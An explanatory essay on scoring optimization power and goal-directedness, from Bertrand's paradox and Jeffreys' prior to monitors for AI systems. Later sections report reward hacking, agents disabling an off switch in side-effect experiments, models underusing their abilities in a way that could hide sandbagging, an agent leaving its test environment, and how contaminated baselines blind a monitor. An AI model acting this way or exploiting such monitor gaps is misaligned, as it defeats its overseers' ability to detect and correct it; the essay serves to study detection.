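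DeepMind's report is more favorable to limiting how far ahead a system plans. In an approach by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, training ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon, and an overseer considers longer-term effects when deciding whether to approve each step. This avoided multi-step reward hacking, including in a task where a language model writes tests and then code. The method needs no distribution over policies, but its safety depends on whether the overseer can recognize a bad step before seeing its consequences.

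## Can symmetry, statistics or physics single out a measure?

A reference policy is an actual system, so people can run it and see what it does. A uniform weighting of outcomes or goals usually describes nothing that exists, so it needs another justification. People have looked for one in the symmetries of a problem, in statistics and in the laws of physics. A rule that singled out one measure would have to give the same weights when someone reapplied it after changing coordinates or after merging or splitting outcomes.

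The simplest rule is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. It assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when nobody knows a reason to favor one. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) repeats one of Keynes's own counterexamples. If a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, the rule gives France a probability of 1/3. Combining Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles" raises that probability to 1/2. The cube factory example showed that the rule's probabilities also depend on the choice of coordinates.

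### Bertrand's chord and Jaynes's straws

Joseph Bertrand published the best-known case in 1888. He asked how likely a randomly drawn chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the center.

| What is uniform | Chance of a long chord | Bits for a long chord |
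|---|---|---|
| Distance of the midpoint from the center | 1/2 | 1 |
| Direction of the chord from one of its ends | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| Position of the midpoint within the circle's area | 1/4 | 2 |

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973) argues that Bertrand's question has one right answer. He proposes applying the principle of indifference to problems instead of events. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size, its position or the observer's orientation, so if the question has an answer, it must be the same for every size, position and orientation.

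Jaynes pictured long straws falling on a floor with a circle drawn on it. Let P(t) be the chance that a chord's midpoint lies within a fraction t of the radius. Now draw a smaller circle with the same center and a fraction a of the radius. The straws that cross it must look the same relative to it as all the straws do relative to the large circle, so

P(ta) = P(t) × P(a).

Only powers satisfy this, so P(t) = t^q for some positive q. A long chord then has probability 2^−q and scores q bits, so any positive score is still possible. Moving the circle by a distance b changes a straw's distance from the center by an amount that depends on b and the straw's direction. The distribution stays the same under this shift only if all distances are equally likely, so q is 1 and a long chord has probability 1/2.

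Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely. Jaynes explained that this was to be expected because any other distribution would have to differ between circles a little way apart, and people who can't be sure of hitting a circle can't control their throws that finely.

This argument is convincing for straws, but it relies on the thrower's lack of control as well as the observer's ignorance. Turner and colleagues' permutations of rewards are also a symmetry, but there is no comparable reason to think that training an AI system shuffles rewards evenly among states.

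### The same symmetries with darts and spinners

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the symmetries that Jaynes used. In one version, each straw is pinned to a dart, and the thrower turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. Moving the circle doesn't move the dart, so the darts must fall evenly over the floor, which makes q equal to 2 and the answer 1/4. To get 1/3, the experimenter spins a needle to choose a point on the rim, then spins it again to choose the chord's direction. The problem doesn't specify which way the experimenter faces at either spin, so both angles must be uniform. Drory describes a physical test of this answer too, with a stick balanced on the rim and released.

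Shifts and rotations of the plane single out different measures for points and for lines. For points, the only measure they all preserve is area, up to a constant factor. For lines, it is the measure that is uniform in direction and in distance from a fixed point. Jaynes's argument therefore doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates once the random object is specified as a line or a point, but the question about chords leaves that unspecified.

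One reply is to accept this and tie each answer to its own experiment, as Caputo and Buonocore (2025) do in *Bertrand's paradox, principle of indifference and frequencies*. Nicholas Shackel objects that the principle of indifference was supposed to work for people who don't know which experiment is being run. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, he also considers being indifferent between the methods, and argues that the paradox then returns because there are many ways to spread weight over measures. The average of the three answers is 0.361, but if straws on a floor and parallel chords at random distances count as two methods, both with the answer 1/2, the average is 0.396.

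Gyenis and Rédei (2012), in *Defusing Bertrand's Paradox*, state the principle of indifference in terms of Haar measure, the measure that a group of symmetries leaves unchanged. On this reading, Bertrand's example shows only that relabeling the possibilities need not turn one such measure into another. They don't think this refutes the principle, but they also deny that any formulation of it can guarantee probabilities that match the world.

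### When a symmetry group fixes the weights

A group of symmetries determines a probability distribution if it is compact and can carry any possibility to any other. Compact groups include all finite groups and the rotations of a circle, but not unlimited shifts and stretches. The permutations of a die's faces give each face a probability of 1/6, and the rotations of a circle give the uniform distribution around its rim.

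If the symmetries can't turn every possibility into every other, they leave some weights undetermined. Rotating a disk never changes how far a point is from the center, so rotational symmetry doesn't determine how to weight different distances. Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, builds a formal version of the principle of indifference in which rotation is the only symmetry of Bertrand's problem, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with this version of the principle.

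If the group isn't compact, the total weight may be infinite. For example, if the rule for an unknown length of time must not depend on the unit, the density must be proportional to 1/t. Every factor of ten, such as 1 to 10 seconds or 10 to 100 seconds, then has the same weight, so someone has to cut the range off at both ends to make the total finite. A range from 0.001 to 1,000 seconds covers six factors of ten, so a time of at most 0.01 seconds has weight 1/6 and scores 2.58 bits. Raising the upper limit to a billion seconds increases the score to 3.58 bits. Norton adds that the symmetry isn't perfect, since people measuring in seconds and people measuring in minutes know who will get the larger number.

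If a distribution must respect too many symmetries, none can satisfy them all. Norton considers a number x between 0 and 1 about which nothing else is known. Replacing x by 1 − x gives a problem of exactly the same form, and so does replacing it by 1 − √(2x − x²), since each replacement undoes itself when repeated. The numbers below 0.2 must then have the same weight as those above 0.8, by the first replacement, and as those above 0.4, by the second, so the numbers between 0.4 and 0.8 have no weight. Repeating the argument with values other than 0.2 removes the weight from the rest of the range.

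Jaynes had met this difficulty in a problem about an unknown mixture of wine and water. He conceded that the problem left so much unspecified that no solution could satisfy every symmetry.

Norton concludes that complete ignorance gives the same degree of belief to every claim that could be true or false, and to each of the narrower claims it consists of, so it isn't a probability distribution. For example, France, Ireland and "the British Isles" all get the same degree. This state of belief stays the same when outcomes are merged or split, but it can't serve as a base measure, because landing in the best half of outcomes would score the same as landing in the best millionth. Eva, in *Principles of Indifference*, defends the principle of indifference with judgments about which claims deserve more confidence than others, but such comparisons alone don't give a value in bits either.

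### Jeffreys' prior

The statistician Harold Jeffreys found a rule that passes the test of coordinates completely. It uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in an unknown quantity. Take a coin that lands heads with probability b. The logarithm of the probability of heads changes with b at the rate 1/b, and that of tails at the rate −1/(1 − b). Fisher information is the average of the squared rates:

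I(b) = b × 1/b² + (1 − b) × 1/(1 − b)² = 1/[b(1 − b)].

Jeffreys' prior has a density proportional to the square root of this. The area under that square root is π, so the density is 1/(π√(b(1 − b))), and

probability that b is at most t = (2/π) arcsin √t.

For t = 0.1 this is 0.205. If someone wants a coin that rarely lands heads and gets one that lands heads with probability 0.1, the score is 2.29 bits, compared with 3.32 bits under a uniform prior.

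The coin can also be described by c = b³. Rates of change with respect to c are those with respect to b times db/dc, so the square root of the Fisher information is also multiplied by db/dc. This is exactly how a density must change for the weights to stay the same. "A bias of at most 0.1" becomes "c is at most 0.001", and the rule still gives it a weight of 0.205.

The rule gives equal weight to steps that are equally easy to detect. Telling a bias of 0.50 from 0.51 takes well over ten times as many coin flips as telling 0.01 from 0.02, so the prior puts more weight near 0 and 1.

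Jeffreys' prior requires a statistical model, which specifies what someone observes and how likely each observation is. Changing what is observed can change the prior, even for the same coin. If an observer flips the coin twice and records the result of each flip, the prior is the same as before. If the observer records only whether both flips were heads, the chance of a "yes" is b², where the bias b is the chance of heads on one flip, and Jeffreys' prior for b² has the arcsine form. A bias of at most 0.1 then means that b² is at most 0.01, which has probability 0.064 and scores 3.97 bits.

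Merging observations can therefore change the score by 1.68 bits. Splitting them leaves the score unchanged if the split adds no information about the coin, as when the observer also notes which half of the table it landed on. According to *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996), Jeffreys himself came to regard such priors as conventions rather than the unique expression of ignorance.

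### Reference priors and the link to empowerment

José Bernardo reached the same prior by a different argument in 1979. His reference prior is the one under which an observer would expect to learn the most from data. *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) explains that the construction measures what the observer learns from one observation as the KL divergence of the updated distribution from the prior, averaged over the possible observations. It then applies the same measure to k independent observations and lets k grow without limit.

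That average is the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the data, so maximizing it over priors is the same calculation as finding a channel's capacity. Empowerment is also a channel capacity. In *High dimensional reference priors*, Clarke and Ghosal credit Bernardo with recognizing that capacity in statistics is the fastest average rate at which anyone could learn from a given kind of data.

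Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved that the maximizing prior tends to Jeffreys' prior under regularity conditions. *The formal definition of reference priors* (2009) describes these as essentially the conditions that make the observer's updated beliefs approach a normal curve. The reason is easy to see for the coin. After many flips, that curve has variance close to 1/(k I(b)). Mutual information is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the updated beliefs. For a prior with density w, this comes to approximately

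½ log₂(k/2πe) + log₂ π − D(w‖J),

where J is Jeffreys' prior. Only the last term depends on w, and it disappears when w equals J. With 1,000 flips the capacity is about 4.6 bits, and four times as many flips add one more.

The limit matters because the best prior for a few flips is very different from Jeffreys' prior. For one flip, it puts all its weight on two coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. For two flips, it adds a fair coin with weight 2/17.

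| Flips observed | Weight on a bias of at most 0.1 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 1.18 |
| Number of flips growing without limit | 0.205 | 2.29 |

For empowerment, the result applies to an agent that sets a continuous quantity, holds it fixed, and gets many independent readings that depend smoothly on it. The maximizing action distribution then approaches Jeffreys' prior, whatever labels or coordinates the actions have. Ordinary n-step empowerment usually doesn't meet these conditions, because the agent takes n actions and reads its sensors once at the end. But one very precise reading can be as informative as many rough ones, since averaging k readings with Gaussian noise divides the variance by k.

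In the cube factory, the gauge determines in this limit whether the measure is uniform in length or in volume. Jeffreys' prior is uniform in length if the gauge measures length with the same small error at every size, and uniform in volume if it measures volume that way. For a robot with known sensors, the sensors therefore determine the measure. An analyst who wants to judge an AI system's influence on an economy has no such gauge and must decide which differences count as equally easy to detect.

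Another weakness is that adding a near-copy of one option can change the weights of the others. Suppose an agent can choose only between coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.9. With unlimited flips, each gets weight 1/2. Adding a third coin with a bias of 0.5001 changes the weights to 1/3 each, because enough flips can distinguish any two of the coins. With a single flip, the third coin gets no weight. Limiting the number of readings therefore protects the weights against differences that are almost undetectable, but someone has to choose the number.

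Other criteria also support Jeffreys' prior. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, show that variants of it asymptotically give the best worst-case data compression for many families of distributions, as long as the best-fitting parameter isn't on the edge of its range. *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence* (2023) finds that Jeffreys' prior also maximizes a broader kind of mutual information when there are no constraints.

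A default distribution has to forecast what would happen without the system. A reference prior is built to make data as informative as possible, so there is no reason to expect it to provide that forecast. Bernardo's *Reference Analysis* offers reference priors as agreed standards for scientific communication and says they are "not descriptions of personal beliefs".

### Liouville's theorem and the weight of heat

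Physics supplies a measure that doesn't depend on an observer's data. In classical mechanics, the complete state (microstate) of a closed system consists of a position and a momentum for every particle. Take a region of such states and let each one evolve. Liouville's theorem says that the volume of the region never changes. For one particle with position q, momentum p and energy H, the equations of motion are

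dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The volume expands at the rate ∂(dq/dt)/∂q + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p. The two terms are the same second derivative of H with opposite signs, so they cancel. A region that stretches in position therefore gets thinner in momentum.

This measure does well on both tests. Any coordinates in which the equations of motion keep this form give the same volume, so nobody has to choose between using momentum and, say, its cube as a coordinate. The volume of a merged state is the sum of its members' volumes. The measure isn't quite unique, because multiplying its density by any function of the energy gives another measure that the motion preserves. The total volume is also infinite unless something limits the available space and energy.

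This approach also has an impressive record in physics. Jaynes points out that James Clerk Maxwell predicted the viscosity of gases by deciding which molecular arrangements were equally possible. The predicted dependence on density seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed the prediction.

Such predictions depend much less on the choice of measure than a score does. They work because nearly all the volume gives nearly the same viscosity, so any other measure that gives the exceptions negligible weight leads to the same prediction. But optimization power is the logarithm of that weight. If two measures give an exceptional set weights of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the set won't occur by chance under either, but the scores differ by 900 bits.

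A larger problem is that most of the volume is thermal detail, which is also why the ice tray ranked ahead of any author. Suppose a computer in a room at 27 °C can write either of two files, and writing the second turns one more joule from its battery into heat. Measured by volume, the outcome with the second file outweighs the other by 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, whatever the files contain. The weights mostly reflect how much energy has become heat, which is hardly ever what people want to know when they ask what an AI system is steering toward.

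A useful score requires grouping the microstates into macrostates, such as "the first file is on the disk", and then weighting the groups. If each group is weighted by its volume, heat dominates the score again. If all groups get equal weight, the result depends on which groups are listed, as it did for France and the British Isles.

Liouville's measure is more useful when applied to the present. We can fix what we know about the room today, weight the microstates consistent with it by volume, and run the laws of motion forward. For a room with its thermostat unplugged in January, this gives a real forecast of the temperature, and the fine thermal detail mostly averages out. But we still have to choose which facts about today to hold fixed and how to change the system being judged. The laws of motion apply equally well to a room without the parcel robot and to one where the robot is switched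 off, and these two defaults gave very different scores.

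## What the scores can and cannot detect

A score can be useful as an alarm even if no base measure is uniquely right. A safety team could compute it for every AI system it runs and investigate the ones that score high. How well this works depends on how often harmless systems score high and dangerous ones score low.

### When a high score is evidence

If the base measure correctly describes what happens without an optimizer, the probability of scoring at least s bits by chance is at most 2^−s. A team that checks a million events a day can then expect up to 977 false alarms a day with a threshold of 10 bits, or about one every three years with a threshold of 30 bits.

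A high score can be weak evidence of optimization even when the false-alarm rate is low, because the strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result with an optimizer divided by its probability without one. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the score to a p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. In the commenter's example, every optimizer achieves at least 100 bits, so a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

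The commenter thought Yudkowsky's reading might work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Suppose its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200 bits, and outcomes vary continuously. The score then has a density of 1/200 per bit with an optimizer and 2^−s ln 2 without one, so the likelihood ratio is

2^s / (200 ln 2).

A score of 10 bits favors an optimizer by 7.4 to 1, but a score of 5 bits counts against one by 4.3 to 1. The break-even point is about 7.1 bits. The team also has to consider how common optimizers are. If only one process in a million is an optimizer, it takes a score of about 27 bits to reach even odds.

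Searching for a goal that fits also weakens the evidence. If the team tries 1,000 unrelated preference orderings on one event and keeps the highest score, that score will reach 10 bits by chance more often than not. Subtracting log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, restores the original guarantee. Yudkowsky's essay describes similar accounting, in which some of the evidence is needed to support the hypothesis that an optimizer exists, some to identify its target and some to estimate its power.

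MEG avoids the problem with p-values because it is an average log likelihood ratio. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* interprets it as the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. As with the lectern, though, evidence against random action proves little if nobody suspected that the actions were random.

### A rusted valve and a purchasing agent

Suppose a valve with eight positions has rusted shut, and a monitor reads its position once an hour for a day. With a uniform baseline and the goal "keep the valve shut", the valve scores 3 bits an hour, or 72 bits in total, which is a false alarm. A controller that kept the valve shut on purpose would produce the same readings, so the likelihood ratio between rust and a controller is 1.

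Forcing a valve open to various positions can show whether a controller or rust was keeping it shut, because only a controller will close it again each time. In Yudkowsky's view, describing a system as an optimizer works better than explaining its mechanism when people can disturb the system enough to lose track of its steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

A baseline can also hide a capable agent. Suppose an AI agent that buys supplies sends 90 percent of orders to a supplier that previously received 2 percent. The team measures the KL divergence of the agent's choices from past orders, but some of those orders date from after the agent started work. The baseline therefore includes some of the agent's own choices, which lowers the divergence.

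| Orders used as the baseline | Supplier's share | Agent's score per order |
|---|---|---|
| All from before the agent | 2% | 4.61 bits |
| Half from before, half from after | 46% | 0.63 bits |
| All from after | 90% | 0 bits |

If a share λ of the baseline is the agent's own behavior, every outcome is at least λ times as likely under the baseline as under the agent, so the divergence can't exceed −log₂ λ. If the agent produced half the records, it can't score more than 1 bit per order, however capable it is. If it produced even 1 percent of them, the limit is 6.64 bits.

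Demski's objection applies in practice, because removing the contaminated records requires knowing what the agent influenced. Developers who compare a new model with its predecessor similarly miss behavior that the two share, because that behavior adds nothing to the divergence.

### Baselines for side effects

Researchers met related problems when they tried to stop agents from doing unnecessary damage while pursuing a goal. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when the world differs from a baseline state, and they compare three baselines.

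| Baseline | What it describes | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes it didn't cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own success |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Earlier effects become part of the baseline |

They tested these baselines on small grids, with performance scaled so that 1 is the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three kinds of penalty made the agent take the sushi off the belt and score 0, because the customer's eating it would have been irreversible.

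In another grid, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, five of the eight versions of the penalty led the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty counted an intact vase as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues had tuned the strength of each penalty separately, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to explain these failures.

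Stepwise inaction solved both problems, but its simplest form misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate how both worlds would continue if the agent did nothing more and compare the results.

This repair still depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. An agent that opens a door on its way out has no reason to close it, since the door is open in every later baseline. For a monitor, this is the same problem as the contaminated purchase records. Stepwise inaction can show what the latest action changed, but not what the system has changed over a year.

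The penalty needs a second weighting to set how much each difference matters. One version averages how much harder each state has become to reach, giving every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues note that people care much more about some states than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. Under the inaction baseline, agents disabled their off switch when this penalty counted only losses of reachability, but not when it also counted gains. A monitor for power-seeking would likewise need to count gains.

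### Language models that don't use their full abilities

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, but the test shows how such a score works. In one task, a model has three to five blocks and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 percent.

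To work out what a model could achieve, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights and built a tower from the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully in the larger task as it did when measuring was its only task. Other tasks added planning, execution and distractions, and each model did 30 runs per setting.

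Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then built its towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the models as well as the tasks.

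The formula's baseline is uniformly random action, but for the tower task the simulation picks two blocks at random and stacks them, which gives an average height of 15 cm. Uniformly random commands might build no tower. Everitt and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two baselines, but a calculation with invented results shows that the difference could matter.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
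| Height built | 16.5 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Height its abilities allow | 17.25 cm | 16.6 cm |
| Score if the baseline is two random blocks (15 cm) | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Score if the baseline is no tower (0 cm) | 0.957 | 0.964 |

With no tower as the baseline, both models look almost fully goal-directed, and their order reverses.

The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model could score low because it is pursuing some other goal, which is what a safety team would most want to know. Because the researchers infer abilities from behavior, a model that held back equally on the small tasks and the large one would seem fully goal-directed. Only if it did better on the large task than the small tasks predicted would it score above 1, showing that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

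### Empowerment estimated from transcripts

A score that needs no stated goal might detect more. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) train a neural network on records of what an agent saw and did. The network learns to pick out what the agent actually saw later from a set of decoys, once given the agent's action and once without it. The improvement from including the action estimates the mutual information between the action and its consequences.

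Effective empowerment uses the agent's own action probabilities instead of the ones that maximize mutual information. Song and colleagues compared it with channel capacity only in two simple games, a grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and found that agents' effective empowerment fell further below capacity as the games got harder. In these games they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, and their estimates ranked states in much the same order as the calculated values, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

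If the base measure is the agent's own behavior, an agent's break-ins score less the more reliably it breaks into a system, which is a serious drawback for detection. Suppose an agent at a login page can either log in or leave, and the two actions have clearly different consequences. An action that the agent takes with probability p then scores −log₂ p. Each login scores 1 bit if the agent logs in half the time, 0.014 bits if it logs in 99 percent of the time, and 0 bits if it always logs in. The channel capacity is 1 bit in all three cases.

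Song and colleagues tested logins on a shop's administration site, where the agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one earlier step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The true value can't be negative, so the estimation error is large compared with the signal. The task also required logging in, so the score identified an influential action rather than an unauthorized one.

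On a set of realistic websites, effective empowerment correlated strongly with task performance in three of four areas. The fourth, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the difficulty was in reasoning about prices. Pooling all four areas reduced the rank correlation to 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for simple measures of how varied an agent's behavior is.

On tasks that used a copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B scored high despite poor results because it visited outside websites, such as the real Reddit, in 40 percent of its runs. The score is misleading as a measure of task ability, but a monitor could use it as a warning that the agent had left the test environment.

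The problem with the toggle board also arose in a real test of language models. In a simulated shop's customer service department, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented many invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. Treating all error messages as one outcome would stop that variety from raising the score, but someone has to decide that the differences between the messages don't matter.

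*Active Inference* (2026) returns to maximizing over action distributions when it proposes empowerment as a measure of agency in AI systems. It distinguishes this potential empowerment from the smaller amount that remains once an agent's preferences restrict what it does. Using potential empowerment avoids giving a score of zero to an agent whose preferences fully determine its actions. However, the measure uses the agent's own beliefs about the effects of its actions, so an agent with false beliefs can get a misleading score.

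### Ranges, fixed comparisons and calibration

One remedy is to report scores under several base measures. For the purchasing agent, the scores would range from 0 to 4.61 bits per order. If the team raises an alarm only when the lowest score is high, false alarms stay rare as long as one of the baselines is right, but a single contaminated baseline is enough to hide the agent. If the team uses the highest score instead, it would catch the agent but also flag the rusted valve. A wide range still shows that the team needs to find out which baseline applies.

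A team can also fix one base measure in advance and compare systems under it. This prevents anyone from choosing the base measure after seeing the results, and a sudden rise in score between two versions of a system is worth investigating even if the absolute number means little. But the team can't assume that the higher-scoring system is more dangerous, because another reasonable base measure may reverse the order, as with models A and B. The situation that gives an agent the most power may also differ from one measure of power to another.

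Calibration deals with the likelihood-ratio objection. Suppose a threshold flags 50 of 1,000 systems known to be harmless and 80 of 100 known to be dangerous. Being flagged then multiplies a system's odds of being dangerous by 16. If one system in 1,000 is dangerous, a flagged system has only a 1.6 percent chance of being dangerous, which may justify a closer look but not a shutdown. Calibration also removes the effect of arbitrary multipliers. If a new base measure triples every score, the threshold triples too and flags the same systems.

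A new measure needs to be tested on good examples, because ranking systems differently doesn't make it better. Finding no false alarms among 300 harmless systems shows only that the false alarm rate is probably below 1 percent. The harmless systems should also include difficult cases. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, recommends negative controls that share surface features with the target behavior but aren't examples of it. For an optimization score, these could include stuck valves and weak models that make varied errors.

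Known dangerous cases are harder to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure of a language model's goals and beliefs. If a model contradicts itself but takes no actions, for example, it isn't clear which statement reflects its belief. Researchers could deliberately train models to misbehave, but a threshold that catches those models may miss a system that developed its goal another way.

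### Looking inside the system

Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, so it would help to examine their mechanisms as well as their behavior. Arghal and colleagues did this in their grid experiments with the language model GPT-OSS-20B, judging its moves against both the real grid and the map they had decoded from its internal activity.

The model's behavior alone revealed a preference for useless keys. When a grid contained one, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A test based only on the stated goal would have counted these moves as mistakes.

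On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But a random move can also fit the decoded map, more often in an open grid than in a narrow corridor. The measured share also falls, from 88.4 percent in fairly open grids to 37.4 percent in mazes, so some of the agreement may be due to chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87 percent compared with 82.5 percent.

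Decoding a map also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Position* therefore asks researchers to state whether their evidence is behavioral, functional or causal, and warns against treating a decoder's accuracy as causal evidence. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once and at certain positions in the text. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions from which they had decoded the map, had no effect.
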